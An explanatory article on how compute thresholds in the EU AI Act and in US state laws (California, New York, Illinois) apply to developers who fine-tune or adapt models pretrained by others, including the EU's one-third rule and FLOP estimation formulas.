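# Compute thresholds in AI regulation and countries that fine-tune rather than pretrain

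## What is a compute threshold, and why does it matter who did the pretraining?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on extra duties. The developer adds up the operations used to train the model and compares the total with the threshold, which is 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in most of the American rules. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of models below the threshold have lighter duties or none.

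Legislators had companies that train very large models from scratch in mind when they set these thresholds. Few countries have such a company. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Dror Poleg charted the estimated training compute of notable models up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Developers elsewhere mostly fine-tune models that others have trained. How a threshold treats them depends on whether pretraining or fine-tuning uses most of the compute.

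### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that a computer combines with a stretch of text to predict what comes next. Making one takes several stages, which different organisations can carry out.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers a very large body of text, cleans it and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch of predictions the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but is not yet much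 use as an assistant.

Post-training turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the algorithm rewards the better ones. Human raters may judge which answers are better, or an automatic check may do so for mathematics and code.

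The developer can then release the model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Or it can publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone can download it, run it and continue training it.

Other developers can adapt a pretrained model in several ways. Ordinary fine-tuning might use a few thousand examples, such as legal questions or medical reports. Continued pretraining takes more compute because it trains the model on a large amount of raw text, often in a language that the original data barely covered. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have done this successfully with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In nearly every case, the adapter starts by downloading a working model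 that took the original developer months of chip time to train.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed over the whole of training. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip performance to the car's speed. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at full speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

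Nobody tallies the operations one by one. Developers estimate them, and there are two standard formulas. One starts from the model and its data:

C = 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain where the 6 comes from. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model, to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, costs about twice as much again, so four. (Some papers write the formula as 6ND, with N for parameters, which invites confusion with the N below.)

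The approximation is good. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The formula needs adjusting in some cases. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P should include only the active ones. Where an adapter freezes part of a model and trains the rest, as is common in fine-tuning, the frozen parameters require four operations each instead of six.

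The other formula starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually reach. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, gives the example of a small language model whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

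Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware formula. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research group Epoch AI, gives 30 to 50% as typical of large training runs. In a March 2026 analysis of company spending, Epoch AI assumed 15 to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. A developer that assumes 50% when its utilisation is actually 25% reports twice the compute it used. Epoch AI therefore prefers to calculate compute from the model and data when it can. Erben and colleagues still recommend the hardware formula to regulators, because a cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long, whereas the size of a model and its dataset are trade secrets. The European Commission accepts either method, within an error margin of 30%. Because legal thresholds are set at powers of ten, errors of this size matter only to developers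 who are already close to one.

### The original case for regulating by compute

When the EU and US thresholds were both new, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) made a largely practical case for using compute. It argues that regulators need a way to pick out the few models worth examining, and that compute has properties other measures lack.

A company can estimate the compute for a large training run before it begins, because it has to book the chips and choose the size of the model and dataset in advance. Rules based on compute can therefore apply during training, for example to protect the weights from theft. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists.

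Training compute is also easy to calculate, since the formulas above need only a few numbers, while specialists still disagree about how to run capability tests. Large runs are hard to hide because the companies that own the data centres have records of chip use, and they can check a developer's figure without seeing its data or designs. A company might tune a model to do badly on a particular test, but it can't easily avoid a compute threshold, because using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model.

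Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million and those for a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming a rental price they call rather optimistic. A high threshold therefore does not affect universities and small firms.

Compute thresholds make sense only if compute is related to danger. The connection starts with scaling laws, which are patterns that researchers found by training models of many sizes. As developers increase compute, along with parameters and data, a model's prediction error on text it has not seen falls along a smooth curve. Models with lower error tend to be better at practical tasks, though some abilities appear in jumps. More capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them for worse things and will also rely on them more.

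None of these three links is strong, and Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They proposed the threshold as an initial filter. A developer that crosses it should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should then decide which safeguards the model needs. They compare this with American environmental practice, where a contaminant above a set concentration prompts a full risk assessment but does not by itself prove harm. They also thought that most AI rules should ignore compute. Discrimination by a hiring tool depends on where an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright just as a large one can.

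Whether a threshold counts fine-tuning compute matters a great deal for adapters. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pretraining compute, so no evidence supported a threshold on total compute. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, and the most they knew of in a large model was 14%. They also argued that downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring each version would overwhelm companies and regulators.

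They knew that this final stage could matter even though it takes little compute. By the estimates they cite, improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20. They proposed building those gains into the threshold, perhaps with a tenfold margin for techniques not yet invented, and testing models with the improvements already applied. This works if the company that pretrains a large model is also the one that regulators watch. But gains increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the approach is now less clearly right. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote in 2025 that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability had weakened.

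### What fine-tuning costs

Take a developer who downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens, which is several billion words and a generous amount for the purpose. The first formula gives

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is about 2,400 times less than 10^25 FLOP and 24,000 times less than 10^26. Eight H100 chips at 50% utilisation would finish in about 12 days and cost around $4,200 at the $1.80 an hour per chip that Heim and Koessler assumed. At 25% utilisation, the job would take about 25 days and cost twice as much, but the FLOP count would be the same.

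The gap comes almost entirely from the data. P is the same for the original developer and the adapter, so the ratio between their totals is the ratio of their token counts. If the original developer had pretrained this model on 36 trillion tokens, a figure that appears twice among the European Commission's examples, it would have used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3,600 times as much as the adapter. To reach 10^25 FLOP through its own training, the adapter would need about 24 trillion tokens, which would amount to a second pretraining.

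Real projects vary widely in how much compute they use, but they stay under the threshold. Erben and colleagues calculated that one post-training step on Tülu 405B, in which the developers trained the model to favour the better of two answers, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model. The work in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting existing models for "sovereign AI" (AI under a country's own control), is near the top of the range. It combined continued pretraining with reinforcement learning and used about 88,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's newer B200 for the larger of two models.

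| Training job | Estimated FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| One preference-training step on a 405-billion-parameter model (Erben and colleagues) | 5 × 10^20 | 20,000 times below |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^21 | 2,400 times below |
| Heavy adaptation of a large model (*Thomson*) | 4.6 × 10^23 | 22 times below |
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B (Erben and colleagues) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 times above |

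Several of the 2024 arguments for compute thresholds are weaker when the developer is an adapter. Data-centre records will not distinguish an adapter renting eight chips from thousands of other small customers. The claim that less compute means a worse model assumes that the developer starts from nothing, but an adapter can spend a few thousand dollars and have a model with most of the abilities of one that cost millions. The argument from cost still holds because the threshold spares small developers, but the 2024 case also treated a small budget as a sign of a weak model, and an adapter with a small budget can have a strong one.

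A law that uses a compute threshold has to specify whose training operations count. If developers who adapt existing models count only their own operations, a country whose developers only adapt models could adopt a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 that covers no domestic developers. If they must also count the operations used to pretrain the base model, a small team that spends two weeks adapting a large enough model exceeds the threshold and takes on duties meant for a company with a data centre.

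In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) favour leaving out of a developer's total the compute behind anything it obtained free and openly from others. They argue that developers who adapt a downloaded model often cannot find out how much compute went into it, and that its abilities are already available to anyone. To close a loophole, they would still count the compute behind a model that the same developer had released in the previous few months. They concede that modest further work on a highly capable model can change its abilities substantially, and they leave open what regulators should do about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, raises the same difficulty in a footnote, saying that policymakers may want different obligations for the first developer and for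 whoever modifies the model later.

When a country's developers mainly fine-tune models pretrained abroad, the pretraining falls under another government's rules or none. The country's own regulator can reach only the fine-tuning, which uses a fraction of a per cent of the total compute. Either that fine-tuning is harmless enough to leave alone, or the regulator needs a criterion other than compute for deciding which adapted models to examine.

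## When does EU law treat a fine-tuned model as a new model?

EU law very rarely treats a fine-tuned model as a new model. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act's preamble allows that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but none of its articles specifies when. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, anyone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

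The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, so the question also matters to developers who fine-tune models outside Europe. If a company in Nairobi or Hanoi uploads a model to a public repository as part of a commercial activity, and people in the EU can download it, the company has put the model on the EU market, even if the download is free.

### Duties at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

The lower of the EU's two thresholds marks out general-purpose models. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can do a wide range of distinct tasks, but this definition includes no numerical test. The preamble adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify. To turn this into a compute threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of very roughly that size, got results between 7.5 ×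 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and chose 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than that counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or can make images or video from a text prompt.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), an April 2025 draft set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it because its examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

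The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it only plays chess or only transcribes speech, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it turns out to be versatile. Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

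The upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, applies to models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes with the most advanced abilities and can spread widely across the EU. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu cited an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had models above this threshold.

| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model under a free and open-source licence | Model with systemic risk |
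|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

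The open-source exemption covers fewer models than are commonly called open source. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A developer does not qualify if it offers the model only through its own paid or ad-funded website, forbids commercial use, or requires a separate licence once the number of users passes some limit. A developer that adapts another model may lose the exemption if the base model's licence obliges it to pass on such licence restrictions. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, even if their licence is open source.

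A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will cross. The Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the main pretraining run starts. It can fine a provider that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 31 July 2026, the Commission announced that its AI Office would start enforcing the rules on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

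The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets this test, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission also wants information about the model's size, design and training data. Promising safeguards does not help, because the Commission still counts a risk that the provider has contained as a risk. The provider must meet all the duties until the Commission tells it that it has accepted the provider's arguments, and must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

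The Commission judges these arguments against the most advanced models at the time, so as those models improve, the provider of a model trained with a little over 10^25 FLOP should find its case easier to make. The threshold stays the same until the Commission adopts a legal act to change it, which the AI Act requires it to do when necessary to keep up with the technology.

Neither number changed in 2026, although the Act was amended. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was signed on 8 July, and the EU's legal database lists it as in force (EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, banned two more practices and gave the AI Office new powers. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still has the 10^25 presumption, and an independent website's list of eleven changes, *Digital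 Omnibus on AI*, includes nothing about compute thresholds. The guidelines on the European Commission's website are still the version of 18 July 2025. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The one-third rule

The rule applies to downstream modifiers, the Commission's term for those who modify a model but are neither its original provider nor working on that provider's behalf. The Commission asks whether their change is big enough to create a new model with a new provider. If the original provider fine-tunes, compresses or extends its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the work takes. It can be unclear who modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the original developer's programming interface without holding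 the weights. The Commission decides such cases one by one, taking into account who controls the weights.

In principle, a fine-tuned model counts as new if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission borrowed this idea from EU product law, under which a substantially overhauled product can count as a new one, and it uses the one-third figure as an indicator of such a change. It gives three reasons for imposing duties at that point. Regulators and downstream companies may need to know how the model's properties have changed. A modification of that size has probably used a lot of data, which matters for copyright. And if the original model carries systemic risk, its provider cannot reasonably be expected to have foreseen how so large a modification would affect that risk.

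The third reason assumes that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The Commission cites no experiment to support this assumption or the one-third threshold, which it bases on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will change the model significantly. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, describes the rule as primarily forward-looking, and says its approach may change.

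The rules are less clear about a small modification that significantly changes a model. The Commission allows exceptions both above and below the 10^23 threshold. It provides none for the one-third rule, although it calls that figure indicative too. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission goes further and tells adapters that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third. An adapter can reasonably rely on that, but a court could disagree.

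The April 2025 draft would have treated far more fine-tuners as providers than the final rule does. It set a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 FLOP that then defined a general-purpose model. artificialintelligenceact.eu wrote at the time that no publicly available model met the draft's thresholds for modifications. That seems doubtful, since fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the final rule, a developer who did this would be far below the threshold for becoming a provider.

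An adapter who crosses the threshold has light duties if the base model carries no systemic risk. The adapter documents its modification, leaving the rest of the model to the original provider, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If it releases the result under a free and open-source licence, it needs only the copyright policy and training summary. If the base model carries systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to carry it too, and the adapter takes on all the duties for such models, including notification, evaluations and cybersecurity. These would be a heavy burden for a small team, but a small team will not reach the threshold, which is a third of the more than 10^25 FLOP used to train the base model.

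A company can also become a model's provider without fine-tuning it. Some developers clearly exclude the EU when they release a model. If a company builds such a model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission considers the company the model's provider. The compute test does not apply, so the company is responsible for a model it did not train and may know little about.

The one-third rule also does not cover changes that involve no training. A company can alter what a product does by rewriting its instructions, connecting it to a database or removing a filter, all without using any training compute. It is often unclear whether such a change is to the "model" or to the "system" around it. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions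 of the two terms are ambiguous and inconsistent at the boundary between them. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and the architecture, and the system as including everything else, such as the interface. Under that definition, the one-third rule covers only changes to the model itself.

### What a third means in tokens

For ordinary training, the rule reduces to a comparison of two quantities of text. With the formula C = 6PD, and M for the number of tokens in the modification, the adapter passes the threshold when

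6 × P × M > (6 × P × D) / 3

The 6 and the P are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

M > D / 3

The amount of new text allowed does not depend on the model's size because the Commission wanted to treat large and small models equally. A fixed number of operations would have allowed less new text for a large model than for a small one.

Suppose a developer pretrained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Another developer that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider after training it on more than 5 trillion tokens. If the second developer freezes nearly all the parameters, each token takes less compute, and the limit rises to about 7.5 trillion tokens.

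All this assumes that the adapter knows how much compute was used to train the original model. If it does not, and cannot be expected to, the Commission first asks it to estimate the figure. If it cannot, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The model in the example is below 10^25, so the substitute is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Dividing by 6 × 70 billion gives about 80 billion tokens, about 1/63 of the 5 trillion calculated earlier.

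| Base model, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens | Original compute (FLOP) | Token limit if the adapter knows the original compute | Token limit if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^23 | 5 trillion | 790 billion |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5 trillion | 79 billion |
| 100 billion parameters | 9 × 10^24 | 5 trillion | 56 billion |

The substitute limit therefore brings back the unequal treatment that the relative rule was meant to avoid. For base models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the more compute the developer used, the more an adapter loses by not knowing the amount. Just below 10^25 FLOP, the adapter's limit is almost 100 times lower than it would be if the amount were known.

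Developers who adapt an existing model will often not know how much compute was used to train it. According to the European Commission's summary, a provider must record the computational resources it used in the documentation for the authorities. For the documentation given to companies that build on the model, the summary lists architecture, parameters, intended tasks and kinds of training data, but not compute. Developers of free and open-source models, which adapters mostly use, are exempt from both requirements. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

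Knowing a model's parameter count (P) doesn't help much without the number of tokens it was trained on (D). The Commission's examples include six language models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. An adapter who guessed the token count from the model's size alone could be wrong by a factor of ten. If the developer publishes either the token count or the chip-hours, adapters don't have to guess.

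Developers working in languages with little digital text cannot practically reach the ordinary limit. Suppose a developer can collect 20 billion tokens of usable text in one such language and continues pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model on all of it. One pass through the text is a 750th of the original training. The Commission counts every pass, and one of its examples is a model whose developer went through 61 billion tokens 164 times. Even so, the developer in this case would need 250 passes to reach 5 trillion tokens. The shortage of text would limit it long before money did, since 5 trillion tokens would cost about $2.1 million in chip time at the H100 price and utilisation assumed earlier.

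This spares small-language projects a good deal of paperwork, but the measure is coarse. If the original data contained one billion tokens of that language, the developer has added twenty times as much, and speakers may find that the model has gone from useless to fluent. To them that is a significant change in capabilities, but the rule compares the new text with all the original training data, in every language. The developer does not have to publish a summary of the texts it used, which writers and publishers in that language might have wanted to see. Copyright law still applies.

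When the original compute is unknown, the same project comes much closer to the threshold. Four passes through 20 billion tokens are enough to reach it, and the chip time costs about $34,000, which a university department could pay. A developer that adds machine-translated text to make up for the shortage reaches it sooner. The heavy adaptation in *Thomson*, at about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, would be about 14 times the threshold if its base model were below 10^25 FLOP and nobody could estimate the original compute. The resulting duties would be modest, and a free and open-source release would need only a copyright policy and a data summary. But the same work on the same model may or may not trigger these duties, depending on what a third party published about the original compute.

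### What counts as training compute

The token comparison works when all the counted compute goes into training passes, which depends on the class of model. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and when deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it counts "cumulative" compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

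Cumulative compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (text that a model wrote for training), unless the data is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, including the 90 it discarded. If the same model writes the samples and is trained on them, each token of training text takes 6 operations per parameter to train on and 20 to generate, because the model writes ten tokens for each one kept, at two operations per parameter each. An adapter who works this way on a model with systemic risk reaches the one-third threshold with fewer than a quarter of the training tokens that the simple formula suggests.

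A developer that starts from an existing model, or merges several, must also count the compute used to train those models.

The Commission does not count compute spent on testing a model for faults, on failed experiments whose results the developer discards, or on training auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores answers in reinforcement learning. In distillation, it also does not count the compute spent training the teacher. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B generate 10 billion tokens and trains a 70-billion-parameter student on them. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP and training the student takes about 4 × 10^21. Both count towards the student's cumulative total, but if the developer makes the text public, only the compute for training the student counts. The roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP that went into the teacher never count, but if the student began as a downloaded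 model, the compute that went into that model does.

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. It gives no reason for exempting the teacher model's training compute. The rules also treat two ways of borrowing ability differently, since an adapter inherits another model's compute by taking over its weights but not by training on its answers.

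The permitted error of 30% matters more for the one-third rule than for a fixed threshold, because the adapter compares two estimates. If the estimates are off by up to 30% in opposite directions, a reported ratio of one third could mean a true ratio anywhere between 18% and 62%. This makes no difference for nearly all adapters today, because their ratios are below one per cent.

### When the total passes 10^25 but the modification is small

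Suppose a base model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, like the 100-billion-parameter model in the table above, and an unrelated company continues its training with another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 2.5 trillion tokens, or about $1.5 million in chip time, and roughly three times what *Thomson* used. The total, 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold for systemic risk, but the company added only a sixth of the original compute, half of what would make it a provider.

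Under the rules for cumulative compute, the 9 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the company's starting weights count toward the modified model, so it should fall under the presumption. The Act requires "the relevant provider" to notify the Commission, but the company is not a provider under the one-third rule. The original developer is a provider, but its model is still at 9 × 10^24 FLOP because work that others do on their own account does not count toward it. The guidelines do not specify who must notify.

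The Commission's April 2025 draft added the original and modification compute together, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary. A modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk whenever the total passed 10^25 FLOP, even if the original model was below that threshold. The final guidelines do not contain this rule. Their passage on systemic risk covers only modifications of models already classified as having systemic risk.

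| Who adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the 9 × 10^24 model | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| The original developer, or a contractor working for it | The original developer must notify |
| An unrelated company that knows the original compute | Not a provider; nobody clearly has to notify |
| An unrelated company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute | Provider of a general-purpose model, because it is 45 times over the substitute threshold; it has no way of knowing that the total has passed 10^25 |

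On the more natural reading, the company in the second row has no obligations. Its compute is below the only figure the Commission has given modifiers, and the Commission removed the rule that would have covered it. The other reading starts from the Act, which bases its presumption on cumulative compute and makes no exception when two companies split the work. The one-third figure is an indicator of significant change, and a modification that takes a model into the systemic-risk class looks like a significant change in systemic risk. If a court accepted that, the company would have been the provider from the start and would have missed its two-week deadline. A cautious company would ask the AI Office before releasing the model, and the Commission encourages such informal contact.

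The gap is narrow for a developer who continues training a single base model. They can reach 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider only if the base model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. Below that range, they would have to add more than a third of the base model's compute, which would make them a provider. Merging leaves a wider gap. A developer can average the weights of two models of the same shape with very little arithmetic. If each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's cumulative compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the developer did almost no training.

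The guidelines also do not address a chain of modifiers. If four companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the last version has nearly three times the compute of the first model. Each company has added less than a third of the compute of the model it received, and the Commission has not specified whether the "original model" is the one the last company downloaded or the first in the chain. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if no provider has notified it, but it must know that the model exists.

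## How do US rules treat models built on other models?

No American law has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for people who modify someone else's model. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that places duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, a developer must have used that much compute itself, so the original developer's compute does not count toward the total of someone who downloads and fine-tunes the model. Congress has not legislated on "frontier" models (the most advanced ones), though two proposals are circulating. The federal government has restricted particular models by name, without using a compute threshold.

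### Federal thresholds that did not last

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The order counted integer as well as floating-point operations, and the later American laws do the same, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

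The order had two complementary definitions of the models it covered, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out. One described a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that is good at dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The other was the operation count, which was to apply until the Commerce Department worked out better technical conditions. Neither definition settled who had to report when one company fine-tuned another's model. Fine-tuning mattered in the verbal definition only as a reason to worry about the original model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

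The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Commerce Department published in the same month, also used 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the figure as the test for "controlled models", which faced several requirements. The framework required export licences only for weights that a company kept private, so developers abroad could still download and fine-tune open-weight models of any size. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework.

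### The line California nearly drew for fine-tuning

In 2024 California came close to enacting a separate threshold for fine-tuned models. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning would have had the full duties of a developer. Fine-tuning below either figure produced a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives caused mass casualties or comparable harm.

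For a base model right at the threshold of 10^26 operations, California's figure of 3 × 10^25 is 30% of the original compute, which is close to the EU's third. But California's figure was fixed, so a company that fine-tuned a model trained with 10^27 operations would have become a developer after adding 3%. Training an ordinary adapter would still have fallen far below the figure, since 3 × 10^25 operations is enough to train a 405-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens.

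SB 1047 differed more from EU law in its treatment of small modifications. Open-source developers objected that the bill would make a company that publishes its weights responsible for what other people do with them, which it can't control. The counter-argument is that usually only the original developer has the money and staff to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. The EU makes a milder version of this assumption, that providers can foresee the effects of small changes.

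According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an online analysis of an early draft of the bill, that draft also covered models below 10^26 operations if their developers expected them to perform as well as 2024 models above that threshold. A cheap fine-tune of a strong base model could therefore have been covered because of its performance alone, regardless of who paid for the pretraining. The legislature later dropped this test.

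Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later kept the 10^26 threshold and has no separate rule for fine-tuned models.

### Three state laws with one definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

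Read alone, this definition would cover developers who only lightly fine-tune a large model. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and a university fine-tunes a copy with another 10^22. The total exceeds 10^26, so the university's copy appears to be a frontier model. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", and according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, that term applies only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The university has used 10^22 operations, so it has no duties. Counting the compute that went into downloaded weights as compute the fine-tuner "used" would strain the wording.

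SB 53's clause on later fine-tuning therefore matters mostly to a company that keeps working on its own model. If the company pretrains with 9 × 10^25 operations and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it has used 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. If it instead publishes the base model and an unrelated company does the same reinforcement learning, the finished model is the same, but neither company has used more than 10^26. The unrelated company could even double the compute behind the 9 × 10^25 model without the law applying to it. EU law has a similar gap, but the one-third rule makes it narrower.

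Counting only a developer's own operations is simpler for developers who adapt existing models, because they need only their own records. The EU rule, by contrast, depends on a figure that the original developer may never have published.

New York and Illinois adopted much the same scheme as California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and of New York's RAISE Act as amended. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

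| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Later fine-tuning | Added to the developer's total | Follows California's model | Follows California's model |
| Annual revenue above which the fuller duties apply | $500 million, including affiliates | $500 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
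| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

A covered developer's obligations depend on its revenue. In California, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill set no particular standard for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

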